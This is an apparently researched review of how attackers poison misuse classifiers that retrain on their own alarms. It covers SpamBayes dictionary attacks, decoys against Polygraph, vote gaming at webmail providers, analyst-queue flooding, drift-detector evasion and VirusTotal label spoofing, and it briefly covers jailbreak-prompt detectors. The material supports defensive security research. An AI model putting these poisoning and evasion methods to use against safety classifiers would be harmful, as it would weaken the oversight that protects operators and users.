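# Poisoning of misuse classifiers that are updated from their own alarms

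## How a misuse classifier is updated from its own alarms

A misuse classifier is a program that decides whether an input is an attempt at forbidden use, for example whether an email is spam, a file is malware, or a prompt asks an AI model for something the provider prohibits. Many operators keep the classifier online-updated after release, meaning they retrain it, at intervals or input by input, on data from its own service. Some of that data comes from the people the classifier is meant to stop, so they can poison it by supplying inputs that train it to make the errors they want. Much of the early experimental work, from the mid-2000s on, tested attacks on worm detectors and spam filters. Spam filters are still the easiest example for understanding how poisoning works.

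### A spam filter retrained every week

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that had by then been downloaded more than 700,000 times. They assumed that an organisation runs the filter on all its users' incoming mail and retrains it periodically, for instance weekly, on everything those users received. This loop has six steps.

1. A message arrives from outside.
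2. The filter scores it. SpamBayes cuts the message into tokens (words, roughly), looks up how strongly each token has gone together with spam in the past, and combines the most telling token scores into one number for the message.
3. The operator selects messages for the next round of training. This organisation takes all of them.
4. A label source, meaning whoever or whatever decides that a collected input counts as malicious or benign, marks each selected message as spam or as legitimate.
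5. The labelled message joins the training set, the collection of examples from which the filter computes its token scores.
6. The operator trains a new version and releases it to score the next week's mail.

A threshold turns the score into a decision. SpamBayes has two thresholds, and it marks a message as spam if the score is above the upper one, legitimate if it is below the lower one, and "unsure" if it is in between. A false positive is a benign input that a classifier flags as malicious, and a false negative is a malicious input that it passes as benign. Moving a threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) describes a malware detector that counts how many groups of detection rules a file sets off. When the detector flagged every file with at least one hit, its false positive rate reached 3.5% in some months. When it required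 more than six hits and a language model judged the files with fewer, the rate fell to about 0.5%, but the detector missed more malware in the last months of the test.

In the SpamBayes setting, a person may label the mail, but other filters can label it themselves. SpamAssassin's auto-learning plugin feeds high-scoring mail to the filter's learning component as spam and low-scoring mail as legitimate, without human review. The plugin's Debian manual page gives the default cut-offs as 12.0 for spam and 0.1 for legitimate mail. When choosing a label, the plugin ignores the points contributed by the learned rules, so the label comes from the rest of the filter. Inputs labelled malicious, however the label was assigned, form the suspicious pool, and the next version of the classifier learns from that pool what an attack looks like.

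The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that comes from the attacker. It means little unless the report also states the unit being counted, such as messages or tokens. In one experiment by Nelson and colleagues, 204 attack messages made up only 2% of the messages in the training set, but each contained a whole dictionary, so together they held more than six times as many tokens as all the genuine mail.

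There is a theoretical bound on the poisoning rate as well, which Kearns and Li proved in 1993 and which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, restate. Suppose an attacker has arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples, and the operator wants a classifier with an error rate of at most ε. In general the attacker can prevent this once

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε).

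For a target error of 1%, the bound on poisoning is just under 1% of the training examples. This is a worst case that assumes the attacker has arbitrary control over the poisoned examples, including their labels, which is more control than most outsiders have.

### Why operators update at all

Concept drift is change over time in what malicious and benign inputs look like. Malware authors rewrite their code to add functions and to escape detection, so a classifier trained on older files becomes less and less accurate on new ones.

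Saul and colleagues measured the loss on a collection of Windows programs sorted by the month in which each first appeared. They trained a decision-tree classifier on files from September 2019 and earlier and did not update it. Its F1 score (which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year. Most of the decline came late in the year. On malware families in its training data, the classifier missed under 5% of files in each of the first nine months and about 15% in the twelfth. When they retrained it every month on an extra 1% of the previous month's files, correctly labelled, the average share of malware it missed fell from 6.4% to 4.2%.

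Classifiers that screen prompts have the same problem. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks (prompts built to get a model past its safety training) and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and then froze it. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. With the threshold set so that 0.1% of benign prompts raised a false alarm, the frozen detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, and a version retrained weekly caught 99.7%. The weekly version did equally well whether it learned from true labels or from its own predictions.

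The researchers approximated real traffic by sampling most of their jailbreaks from a website according to its users' votes. They also assumed an attacker who is unaware of the detector or does not try to evade it. The comparison therefore measures only how much updating helps against drift when nobody is trying to steer the update.

An operator can also retrain only when the data seem to have changed. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, did this with three statistical triggers and got accuracy comparable to constant retraining while training far fewer models. Their classifiers only distinguished one family of Android malware from another. The researchers also tuned the settings on the test data, so they describe the results as an upper bound, not an estimate of performance in realistic deployment.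 An attacker can also target the trigger. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks on a drift detector and classifier together and found that attacks designed for the classifier work differently on the detector.

Some operators may be able to stop retraining. Trident, the full system of Saul and colleagues, combines the frozen decision tree with rules about what a program does when it runs and a language model's assessment of that behaviour. Its F1 score was 0.975 at both the start and end of the year, with no new labels. The language model's training data may have included these old files, so the researchers tested the rules alone on malware from 2026. The rules caught 93.9%, close to the 94.2% they caught in the older collection. The researchers had no new benign files, so the false positive rate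 on current software remains unknown. The method also requires running every file in an isolated environment, which can take five minutes or more.

Everyone else has to update their classifier, and some early research suggested that doing so also protects it. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reported research in which retraining a spam filter defeated every type of attack under test, even when the retraining data contained poison, and it called regular retraining vital. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, published the same year, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues argued that a learner that keeps changing gives an adversary the chance to shape the change, and that the operator may find it hard to notice if the adversary goes slowly.

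### What an outsider can touch

An attacker can reach much of the loop without breaking into anything. Step 1 is open to attackers because anyone can send an email. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) points out that a sender chooses a message's content but cannot fully determine its route or arrival time, and has no control over the information that mail relays add. Nelson and colleagues therefore let their attacker write message bodies but not headers. The score in step 2 depends on the content, so a sender who knows roughly how the filter works can aim for a high or low score.

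An attacker who controls an input may not control whether the operator selects it for training. If the operator of a mail filter trains on all mail, every attack message enters the training set. If the operator trains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker has to write poisoned messages that the current filter also misclassifies, which Nelson and colleagues thought might be possible. Malware analysts have to be more selective, because labelling a new file takes manual reverse engineering or a slow run in a sandbox. They work within a label budget, the number of inputs they can examine in a given period. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), they usually label the files that seem likely to be most informative for the update. An outsider who knows the selection rule could presumably build files that satisfy it.

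Labels are harder for an attacker to manipulate. Nelson and colleagues assumed that every attack message enters the training set as spam, because it is spam and a careful person would label it that way. Huang and colleagues thought it difficult to trick users into marking spam as legitimate. They thought an attacker could more realistically scramble a legitimate message and add spam-like elements until the recipient mistakes it for spam. They made an exception for web-based mail services, where many of the users who label messages may themselves be malicious.

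If labels are assigned automatically from the score, as in SpamAssassin's auto-learning, a sender who can influence the score also has some influence over the label. *ADAPT* (2025) presents a malware classifier trained partly on pseudo-labels, which are labels that the classifier gives to new data and then treats as true. The paper warns that an attacker could plant samples among the unlabelled data and so reinforce the classifier's wrong predictions. It lists defence against such targeted poisoning as an open problem.

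An outsider can influence steps 5 and 6 only indirectly, through volume and timing. Sending more messages raises the poisoning rate. The attack also works only if the operator retrains the classifier before the attacker wants to use the result, which Barreno and colleagues (2010) call the main limitation of one such attack. The attacker cannot control whether the operator trains a new model on all the accumulated data or continues training the old one.

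### Kinds of attack

Barreno and colleagues proposed the standard classification of attacks on learning systems in 2006 and developed it in 2010. It has three axes. Influence separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which exploit the finished classifier without affecting its training. Security violation is the type of error the attacker wants to cause. An integrity attack gets malicious inputs through as false negatives, and an availability attack blocks legitimate use, usually through false positives. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks on a single input or a small set to indiscriminate attacks, where any error of the right kind will do. Huang and colleagues later added privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the classifier.

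| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Extra traffic along one network route makes a detector overlook a later flood on that route | Malware carries a meaningless marker until the detector depends on it, then drops the marker |
| Causative, availability | Spam full of a competitor's name makes the filter block the competitor's bids | Spam containing a whole dictionary makes the filter block ordinary mail |
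| Exploratory, integrity | A spammer disguises one chosen message | A spammer varies many campaigns to see which get through |
| Exploratory, availability | A spammer forges one person's address as the sender, and the angry replies bury that inbox | The same, against any of several inboxes |

Causative attacks are poisoning attacks. The network route example comes from an experiment by Huang and colleagues on a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like on a large backbone network. An attacker who could see only local conditions added harmless traffic that raised the average load on the links by 10%. This increased the share of later denial-of-service attacks that the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%. The detector learns from traffic it classifies as normal, so the attacker benefits from going unnoticed. In the dictionary attack, the attacker instead needs their emails to be labelled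 "spam".

Evasion, the exploratory integrity attack, changes an input and leaves the classifier as it was. Barreno and colleagues describe how a spammer could use either evasion or poisoning. To evade the filter, the spammer swaps common spam words for rarer synonyms. To poison it, the spammer first sends innocuous messages containing the words of the sales pitch in a different order. A filter that only counts words treats the two texts as identical, so if it learns the harmless version as legitimate mail, the spammer can then send the pitch unaltered. One way to tell the methods apart is to run the final message through the version of the filter from before the update, which would pass the disguised message but block the plain pitch.

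An attacker can use both evasion and poisoning. But when Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010, spammers' known attacks on working filters tended to be evasion, and the researchers had devised the poisoning attacks on SpamBayes themselves.

### What an alarm is worth to the attacker

Unlike a frozen filter, an online-updated filter may catch a message and still serve the sender's purpose, because the alarm that blocks the message can also put it in the suspicious pool. Nelson and colleagues needed 101 attack messages, all correctly labeled, to degrade SpamBayes when its training set held 10,000 messages. They expected most users to gain nothing from keeping the degraded filter.

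SpamBayes, however, is a simple program that scores each word independently. An AI provider today might have analysts review flagged prompts, or might use rapid response, which means retraining a prompt classifier on machine-written variants of a few jailbreaks caught in deployment. A hundred bad examples might do less harm in these systems, or conceivably more. How much influence over the classifier's next version does an attacker gain just by triggering its alarm?

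## Labels from analysts and users

An alarm changes the next version of a classifier only after the alarm has been labeled. An analyst or user who provides labels sees only part of the traffic, and an attacker can try to influence both which inputs that person sees and how they label them.

### Missed attacks leave no label

Suppose analysts review all the inputs that the classifier flags and no others. They mark false positives as benign, and the classifier can learn from the corrections. But they never see false negatives, so those inputs are never labeled, and an attacker who has found a gap can keep using it.

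Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting. A sorter who wants to know whether an apple is bad has to bite into it, and can't sell it afterwards. *Apple Tasting and Nearly One-Sided Learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced a model in which inputs arrive one at a time and the learner predicts 0 or 1 for each. The learner receives the true label only when it predicts 1. For a misuse classifier whose operator reviews only alarms, predicting 1 means flagging the input.

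In the standard version of online learning, the learner finds out the right answer every time. If some rule in the set H of candidate rules fits all the data, the best learner makes at most L(H) mistakes, however long it runs. L(H), the Littlestone dimension, measures how complicated the set of rules is. One-sided feedback weakens this guarantee. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, proved that a learner can keep its mistakes over T inputs to the order of

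√(L(H) · T · log T).

This bound keeps growing with traffic, slightly more than doubling when the number of inputs quadruples. It holds for any sequence of inputs, including one an adversary picks, but it assumes that every label the learner sees is correct. *Apple Tasting* (2024) extended the theory to noisy labels, a case that Helmbold and colleagues had left open.

Nearly all earlier learners for this setting made some predictions at random. Chase and Mehalel gave the first widely applicable deterministic learner. Both random and deterministic learners have to flag some inputs partly to find out what they are. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between classifying accurately now and gathering information for later.

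Unlike in the model, an operator can have an analyst read messages that the filter has already delivered. This takes analyst time, but nobody loses any mail. When attacks are rare, analysts have to read many messages to find one. If a classifier passes 100,000 inputs a day, 50 of them from a new attack, and analysts read 100 of the passed inputs at random, they will find an input from the attack about once every 20 days on average.

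Webmail filters, by contrast, get few corrections for mail they block by mistake. Users can report spam that reaches their inboxes, but Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen wrote in *The War Against Spam*, an account of Gmail's defences by Google engineers, that many users hardly ever looked in the spam folder. Users also labelled only the filter's errors, so Google had to pick its own examples of correctly delivered mail. If fewer than half the recipients reported a new kind of spam, most of it could enter the training set as legitimate. Google used several heuristics to reduce this problem. Sorting the spam folder by score would have encouraged users to find mistakes, but Taylor and colleagues noted that it would also have helped spammers, who regularly test whether their messages get through.

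### Spending a label budget

An operator who can't afford to label everything can use the classifier's own scores to decide what analysts should read. Researchers call this active learning. The simplest version picks the inputs about which the classifier is least certain. If f(x) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that file x is malware, then the uncertainty is

U(x) = 1 − max(f(x), 1 − f(x)).

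A file with f(x) = 0.5 has the highest possible uncertainty, 0.5, and goes to the top of the list.

Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, tested how well a classifier performs when few new apps are labelled. They first trained it on about 30,500 Android apps from 2012. Each month after that, they selected new apps for labelling, updated the classifier and tested it on the following month's apps. Their smallest budget was 50 labels a month, which covered about 1% of the roughly 4,900 new apps a month in their 2014 data.

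A classifier that was never updated missed 38% of malware on average over the seven years of data. The best new method missed 15% with 50 labels a month and 8% with 400. On a second collection, from 2019 to 2021, it missed 28% with 50 labels a month, while the best older method missed 49%.

The method selects apps for an analyst to label by comparing each new app with the most similar apps in the training set, rather than by plain uncertainty. If these neighbours have conflicting labels, the app goes to the analyst. In one example, the method selected an app from a new malware family called umpay because it fell between the benign and the malicious apps. It did not select two altered apps from a known family because they fell among other malware.

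This kind of selection draws on passed inputs as well as flagged ones, so it finds some misses that alarm-only review would not, but it doesn't find the confident ones. Under the simple formula, malware that the classifier scores at 0.02 has an uncertainty of 0.02 and stays near the bottom of the list. An attacker who gets a file scored that low has evaded the classifier and will probably evade the analyst too.

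The 50 labels added each month improve accuracy so much that an attacker would benefit from controlling them. An attacker who got 25 files into one month's selection would supply half of that month's new labels but less than 0.1% of the whole training set. The share of new labels may be the better guide to the attacker's influence. Chen and colleagues got better results by continuing to train the old model than by starting from scratch, and they suspected the reason was that continued training put more emphasis on the newest samples.

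### Flooding the queue

An attacker can also use up the analysts' review capacity by sending decoys, inputs whose only purpose is to set off the classifier. For example, an operator might receive 200 genuine alarms a day and have enough analysts to review 200. If an attacker adds 1,800 decoys a day, the queue grows to 2,000 alarms. If the analysts then choose alarms at random, the chance that they review any given genuine alarm drops from 100% to 10%. On an average day they review 20 genuine alarms and 180 decoys, so the decoys also account for 90% of the day's new labels.

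Flooding hides small attacks better than large ones. An attack that sets off one alarm escapes review nine times out of ten. If an attack sets off 30, analysts have about a 96% chance of reading at least one, which may be enough for them to recognise the rest. The operator would also notice a tenfold rise in alarms and could respond with limits per account, but in the meantime analysts could still review only 200 alarms.

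If the operator sends the highest-ranked alarms to analysts first and all the decoys rank below the genuine alarms, the analysts still read all 200 genuine alarms. But an attacker who knows the ranking rule can keep them from reading any genuine alarms with only 200 decoys that rank higher. As a compromise, the operator can fill half of the places by rank and the other half at random from the remaining alarms. The table gives the expected number of genuine alarms reviewed per day, with 1,800 decoys in the queue.

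| How the operator fills 200 reviews | Decoys rank below genuine alarms | Decoys rank above genuine alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 20 |
| By rank | 200 | 0 |
| Half by rank, half at random | about 105 | about 11 |

The mixed rule loses nearly half the benefit of ranking when the decoys are poor, but it prevents an attacker who has worked out the ranking from shutting out genuine alarms completely.

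*Adversarial Learning* (2017), a critical review of the field, describes an attack on the selection rule used with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary. The adversary "salts" the unlabelled inputs from which the operator will select, and the review discusses a mixed selection strategy as a counter. *Adversarial Active Learning* (2014), an open-problem paper by Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, argues that security needs active learning more than other fields do, because attackers keep changing their content and the classifier constantly needs fresh labels. It also argues that active learning adds vulnerabilities and makes some existing ones worse, and it proposes a software testbed for studying such attacks.

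### Poisoning through a drift detector

An operator can rank inputs by uncertainty, by how little they resemble the training data, or by both. *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* describes a Microsoft system that uses both criteria and sends uncertain and anomalous commands to an analyst. A program that looks for inputs unlike the training data is called a drift detector. Yang and colleagues attacked two drift detectors for malware, CADE and Transcendent, each working alongside a classifier.

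CADE uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a file's features into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original features from that list. Training pulls files of the same class together in the compressed space and pushes benign and malicious files apart. The average position of a class is its centre. If a new file lies at distance d from the centre, and the training files of that class lie at a median distance m, the file's anomaly score for the class is

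|d − m| / (b · m),

where b is a fixed constant. CADE computes this for every class and keeps the lowest score, so a file counts as drifted only if it fits none of them.

For each class, Transcendent computes the share of training files that fit the class no better than the new file does. It then multiplies the share for the predicted class by one minus the highest share for any other class. A lower product means the file has drifted more. For example, a file with a share of 0.8 for benign and 0.05 for malware gets 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, while a file with shares of 0.1 and 0.05 gets 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095.

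In most of the experiments, analysts examined the 500 most drifted files in a month's collection of 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 Android apps and blocked any malware they found. The attacker therefore had to get the malware past the classifier and keep it out of the top 500.

Yang and colleagues' attacker knew 10% of the benign files and 10% of the malware in the original training set. The attacker trained substitute models on these files and used them to compute a single pattern of changes to apply to any file. The pattern could only add content, such as unused space at the end of the file, because removing content might stop the program from working.

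To poison the classifier, the attacker adds the pattern to harmless programs and uploads them to a platform from which the operator collects recent files. Yang and colleagues assumed that the operator correctly labels all of them as benign, so this is correct-label poisoning. The retrained classifier associates the pattern with benign software, and the attacker then adds the same pattern to malware. The drift detector makes this harder because the harmless programs have to look unfamiliar enough for the operator to select them for training, while the malware has to look familiar enough to escape review.

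The attack nearly always worked against the classifier alone. With the largest pattern and the best substitute model, 100 poisoned files, about 0.4% of the Windows training files, got all the malware through. But the same pattern also got all the malware past a classifier trained without poisoned files.

The smallest patterns are a better test of what poisoning adds. With the same substitute model, the smallest Windows pattern got 77.7% of malware past the clean classifier and 85.5% past one trained on 1,000 poisoned files. For Android, 4,000 poisoned apps raised the share from 72.1% to 87.8%. With a different substitute model, the Windows share fell from 78.5% to 73.7% after poisoning. Most of the attacker's success in these experiments came from evasion, and poisoning added a modest and uneven amount.

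When the malware also had to get past the drift detector, adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. This happened with CADE, and with Transcendent when it used the same kind of autoencoder. Yang and colleagues attribute this to crowding. The autoencoder has to keep the poisoned files distinct from one another to rebuild them, but space near the benign centre is limited, so it moves files with the pattern further out, where they look drifted. In one set of Windows runs, their average distance from the benign centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, the distance on Windows files fell slightly, so an operator can't rely on crowding for protection.

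The choice of detector also affected evasion without poisoning. Bigger changes to a file sometimes made the combined attack on CADE less successful, because the file began to look unlike anything in the training set. Transcendent was much easier to evade when it used the internal features of an ordinary classifier, whose training does not force benign and malicious files far apart.

Yang and colleagues added only the attacker's files to the training set, to isolate the effect of the poison. In practice, the attacker would first have to get poisoned files selected ahead of genuine new ones, a step the experiment skips. The largest batches, of 1,000 and 4,000 files, also exceed the 500 files that the analysts could examine in the month.

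*Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) tested an attack on the selection step, though with image classifiers. The operator sent an image to human labellers if the classifier's two highest class scores were close together. The attacker trained a program to generate faint patterns that brought the two scores together but that people were unlikely to notice. After retraining, the classifier gave more than 90% of images with the pattern the label the attacker wanted. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the attacker needed fewer than one attack image for every 1,000 real training images.

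The researchers then ran the attack against their own model on Amazon's commercial labelling service. Every image with the pattern passed the selection rule. The crowdworkers gave 98.1% of them the intended label, compared with 99.1% for clean images. The operator in this study did not cap the number of reviews, so the attack images did not have to displace other images. Getting a file into a monthly list of 50 would be harder.

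Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues saw no easy defence. A filter that discards unusual inputs would also discard the new material the operator wants the classifier to learn.

### When the analyst is wrong

The crowdworkers labelled most of the attack images correctly. Yang and colleagues assumed that labels were correct, and Chen and colleagues simulated their analyst with antivirus verdicts collected long after each app appeared. *End-to-End Active Learning for Computer Security Experts* (2018), from France's national cybersecurity agency, criticises research that treats annotators as "mere oracles" who supply the truth on request. *DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar complaint about research on malware classifiers, saying that retraining depends on a level of label accuracy that is "often unrealistic".

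Analysts probably mislabel more of the files that enter the training set than their error rate on ordinary files would suggest. The operator sends them the files that the classifier found hardest or strangest, and some of what confuses a classifier will also confuse a person. At an error rate of 4%, analysts who label 50 files a month will get about two wrong. An attacker could try to increase that number by building files that are hard to judge, like the scrambled messages that Huang and colleagues imagined.

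He and colleagues tried to get more information from each review. Their system asks the analyst to label the file and to correct the behaviours the system has attributed to it, such as remote control or stealthy downloading. Compared with retraining on labels alone, this raised the F1 score by 168% with ten reviewed files and by 6% with 100. Retraining on a few labels alone evidently works badly, so a wrong label probably does the most damage to operators who review the fewest files.

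Users have less training than analysts and are often unsure. *Shades of Gray*, a study of ambiguous email, cites a 2010 survey by the Messaging Anti-Abuse Working Group, an industry body, in which 57% of the people who had opened spam said they did so on purpose because they could not tell whether it was spam. Some of the votes that train a spam filter will therefore be honest mistakes.

### Votes from accounts the attacker controls

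On a webmail service, an attacker can open accounts, or take over other people's, and vote on labels from them, without having to fool other users into mislabeling messages.

An attacker needs fewer accounts than the size of an email service suggests, because few users label their messages. Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) observed in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* that most users of services such as Yahoo Mail and Gmail give very little feedback. Suppose a spam campaign reaches 10,000 inboxes and 300 recipients report it. If the attacker controls 400 of the other inboxes and marks the message "not spam" in each, a simple count favours the attacker by 400 to 300, even though the attacker holds only 4% of the inboxes.

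Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, found that spammers at a large webmail provider used bots to make compromised accounts vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The spammers were already using these accounts to send spam. The researchers called this a vote gaming attack and used four months of voting data to develop a clustering method for finding such accounts. It identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%. They rated it nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods for finding bots that send spam from compromised accounts.

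The votes helped the spammers even before anyone retrained a classifier. Ramachandran and colleagues explain that mislabelled spam lets the spammer's IP addresses keep sending longer. This can happen in a system like the one Taylor and colleagues describe at Gmail, which kept a running count of spam and legitimate mail from each source, partly from users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam", and turned the count into a reputation score. It immediately labelled mail from sources with a very low reputation as spam. Reputations could change very quickly, so a burst of false votes might protect a sender within a single campaign.

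Google was still seeing such attacks years later. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as "not spam" to throw off the Gmail filter. He counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He gives no figures for how far any of them moved the filter, but they show that spammers were by then regularly manipulating labels to attack a working classifier.

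Attackers can also report legitimate users or content as abusive, for instance to hurt a competitor or take revenge. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponization, and he reproduces a black-market post that discusses how to use Google to take out a competitor. In 2017, a group of users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app. In a spam filter, enough false reports would put a legitimate sender's mail in the suspicious pool, and the next version of the filter would learn to block it.

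Bursztein advises against letting feedback trigger penalties directly. He recommends checking whether reports are authentic and combining them with other signals before acting on them. He also warns against assuming that the owner of suspiciously popular content bought the popularity. Google had seen many attackers give fake approval to innocent people's content, either to hide their own activity or to get Google to punish the owner.

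## Labels from automated alarms

Analysts can label a few hundred files a month, which is far too few for many malware classifiers. *MH-1M* (2025) describes a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, which would take about 280 years to label at 400 apps a month. Worms can also spread faster than anyone can study them. Operators therefore often use one detector to label another's training data. The labels may come from a network monitor, an antivirus program or, for prompts, a language model.

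The labelling detector usually examines different features from the learner, the classifier in training. This is partly why its labels are useful, since a labeller that examined the same features would tend to repeat the learner's mistakes. But it also gives an attacker an opening. Write g(x) for the label that the labelling detector gives to an input x, and φ(x) for the features that the learner computes from x. The attacker wants an altered input x′ such that

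g(x′) ≠ g(x) while φ(x′) ≈ φ(x).

The learner then trains on an example that looks almost the same as x but has the opposite label. After enough such examples, it will probably misclassify x.

### Decoys sent beside a worm

An early attack of this kind exploited labellers that judged traffic mostly by its source or destination. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, attacked Polygraph, a system that automatically wrote signatures for new polymorphic worms. Each copy of a polymorphic worm scrambled most of its own bytes, but the few bytes that exploited the victim's software had to stay fixed. Polygraph searched a pool of suspicious network flows for content that the flows shared and that innocent traffic mostly lacked.

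A separate program filled the pool, for example by collecting everything sent to a honeypot (a machine with no legitimate visitors) or everything sent by a computer that had probed many unused addresses. Perdisci and colleagues imagined a worm that sends a harmless decoy along with each copy of itself. The decoy has the same source and destination as the worm, so both enter the pool.

One design used two layers of honeypots and recorded only the outgoing traffic of machines that a worm had infected. Decoys still enter the pool, even though they infect nothing, because an infected honeypot sends out a new decoy with each new copy of the worm.

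Polygraph's developers reported that it tolerated at least 80% noise in the suspicious pool. This figure fits the rule for one of its three signature types, which uses any string found in at least 20% of the pool. With four unrelated flows for every worm flow, the worm's fixed bytes appear in exactly 20% of the pool. A fifth unrelated flow lowers their share to about 17%, so Polygraph discards them.

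Random noise does little harm below that level because unrelated flows share little except ordinary protocol text, which is also common in innocent traffic. Perdisci and colleagues designed their decoys to make Polygraph learn the wrong signatures, and they needed only one or two per worm.

Polygraph built two of its signature types by grouping flows whose shared content was rarest in innocent traffic. If each byte of a string independently has probability p of matching an innocent flow, a string of n bytes matches with probability pⁿ, so longer shared strings look more distinctive. Each decoy reused random material from its own copy of the worm but left out the fixed bytes. If that copy shared more bytes with its decoy than with other copies, Polygraph tended to pair it with the decoy. The resulting signature described that pair and missed the next copy.

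The third signature type added up scores for suspicious strings. For this type, the decoys carried text fragments that appear in roughly 5% to 20% of innocent web requests. Because these fragments were common in the suspicious pool, Polygraph treated them as signs of the worm, and some innocent requests scored higher than the worm. In one test with a single decoy per worm, the highest threshold that caught every worm also flagged 11.74% of innocent flows. Any higher threshold missed all the worms.

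With one decoy per worm, decoys made up 50% of the suspicious pool, and all three signature types failed together in 44% of runs with one choice of fragments and 20% with another. With two decoys per worm, the rates rose to 62% and 85%. Polygraph therefore still produced at least one usable signature in most runs with one decoy, although an operator would have had to work out which signature worked. Perdisci and colleagues rebuilt Polygraph from its published description, because the software was not public, and they simulated the worm.

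They considered counting each byte of a flow only once when adding up scores, which would weaken the decoys against the third signature type. They thought the attack might still work, though with fewer false positives. They preferred combining several sensors that interpret what traffic does on both hosts and networks, but left this for future work.

### How antivirus verdicts become labels

Malware researchers commonly get their labels from VirusTotal, an online service that scans a file with around 70 antivirus engines and reports each engine's verdict. Anyone can upload a file, and subscribers can download files that others have uploaded. VirusTotal does not decide whether a file is malicious, so researchers apply their own rules. Salem, Banescu and Pretschner (2020), in *Maat*, found that these rules ranged from requiring a single alarm to requiring alarms from half the engines.

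Antivirus engines still rely heavily on signatures, which match small pieces of known malware. A learner usually computes broader properties, such as which system functions a program calls or how its bytes are distributed. A small change to the program can therefore add or remove a signature match while barely changing the learner's features.

Asking many engines helps less than one might expect, because engines can share mistakes. Some vendors license their engines to others, so *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Miller and colleagues, 2025) counts only products with no known relationship. *AndroTruth* (2025), a benchmark built on reports by human experts, warns about software that combines engines' verdicts into a single malware family name. Such software may repeat an error that several engines share.

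Verdicts also change over time. Salem and colleagues found an app that no engine had flagged in 2013 and that a published data set listed as benign. In 2018, 17 engines flagged it, but in 2019 only 10 did. VirusTotal did not regularly rescan its files, so a wrong verdict could remain until a user asked for a new scan.

Some data sets depend on antivirus verdicts even when their builders don't collect the verdicts themselves. For *RawMal-TF*, Bálik, Jureček and Stamp (2025) abandoned a plan to label Windows malware from VirusTotal reports. Instead, they labelled one half of the collection by malware type, using existing labels that another tool had derived from antivirus verdicts.

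### Benign apps with malicious labels

In *Trust Under Siege* (2025), Lan, Demetrio and colleagues introduced label spoofing, which means altering a benign input so that an automated alarm labels it malicious. They placed a small fragment of known malware inside benign Android apps. The fragment never runs, so the apps behave as before. They put it in a part of the app that three widely used feature extractors ignore, so the learner's features did not change.

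They uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal, and every app was flagged, on average by 13 of 62 engines. The paper's introduction gives the average as 20, and two case-study apps drew 22 alarms each. As a control, the researchers uploaded 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and repacked without adding anything. No engine flagged any of these, so the added fragments must have caused the alarms. VirusTotal deleted the 160 altered apps at the researchers' request.

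To avoid polluting a public source, Lan and colleagues simulated the rest of the attack. They used about 40,000 apps, half of them malware, and trained on 80% of the full set. They labeled some benign training apps as malicious and measured how much malware the retrained classifiers caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The poisoning rates in the table are shares of the whole training set.

| Classifier | No poison | 1% | 10% | 20% |
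|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% | 23.4% |
| Boosted decision trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% | 71.8% |
| Neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| Random forest on sequences of function calls | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% | 40.8% |
| Random forest on maps of function calls | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% | 56.2% |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, or 328 apps, the neural network lost nearly 12 percentage points, but its results varied about that much from run to run. The other classifiers lost between 1.3 and 3.6 points. With a looser threshold allowing 1% false positives, none lost more than 2 points. An attacker would need to get thousands of spoofed apps into the training set to seriously damage most of these classifiers.

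Because the features stayed the same, these spoofed labels amounted to random labelling errors. *LAMDA* (2025), another Android benchmark, warns that errors concentrated in particular regions of feature space do more harm than errors spread evenly. An attacker can concentrate these errors around a single app.

Lan and colleagues targeted TikTok. They generated slight variations of its features, labelled them all malicious and added them to the training set. With five variations (0.015% of the training set) and a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, four of the five classifiers flagged the genuine app in every run, and the neural network flagged it in 80% of runs. The classifiers' accuracy on other apps changed little.

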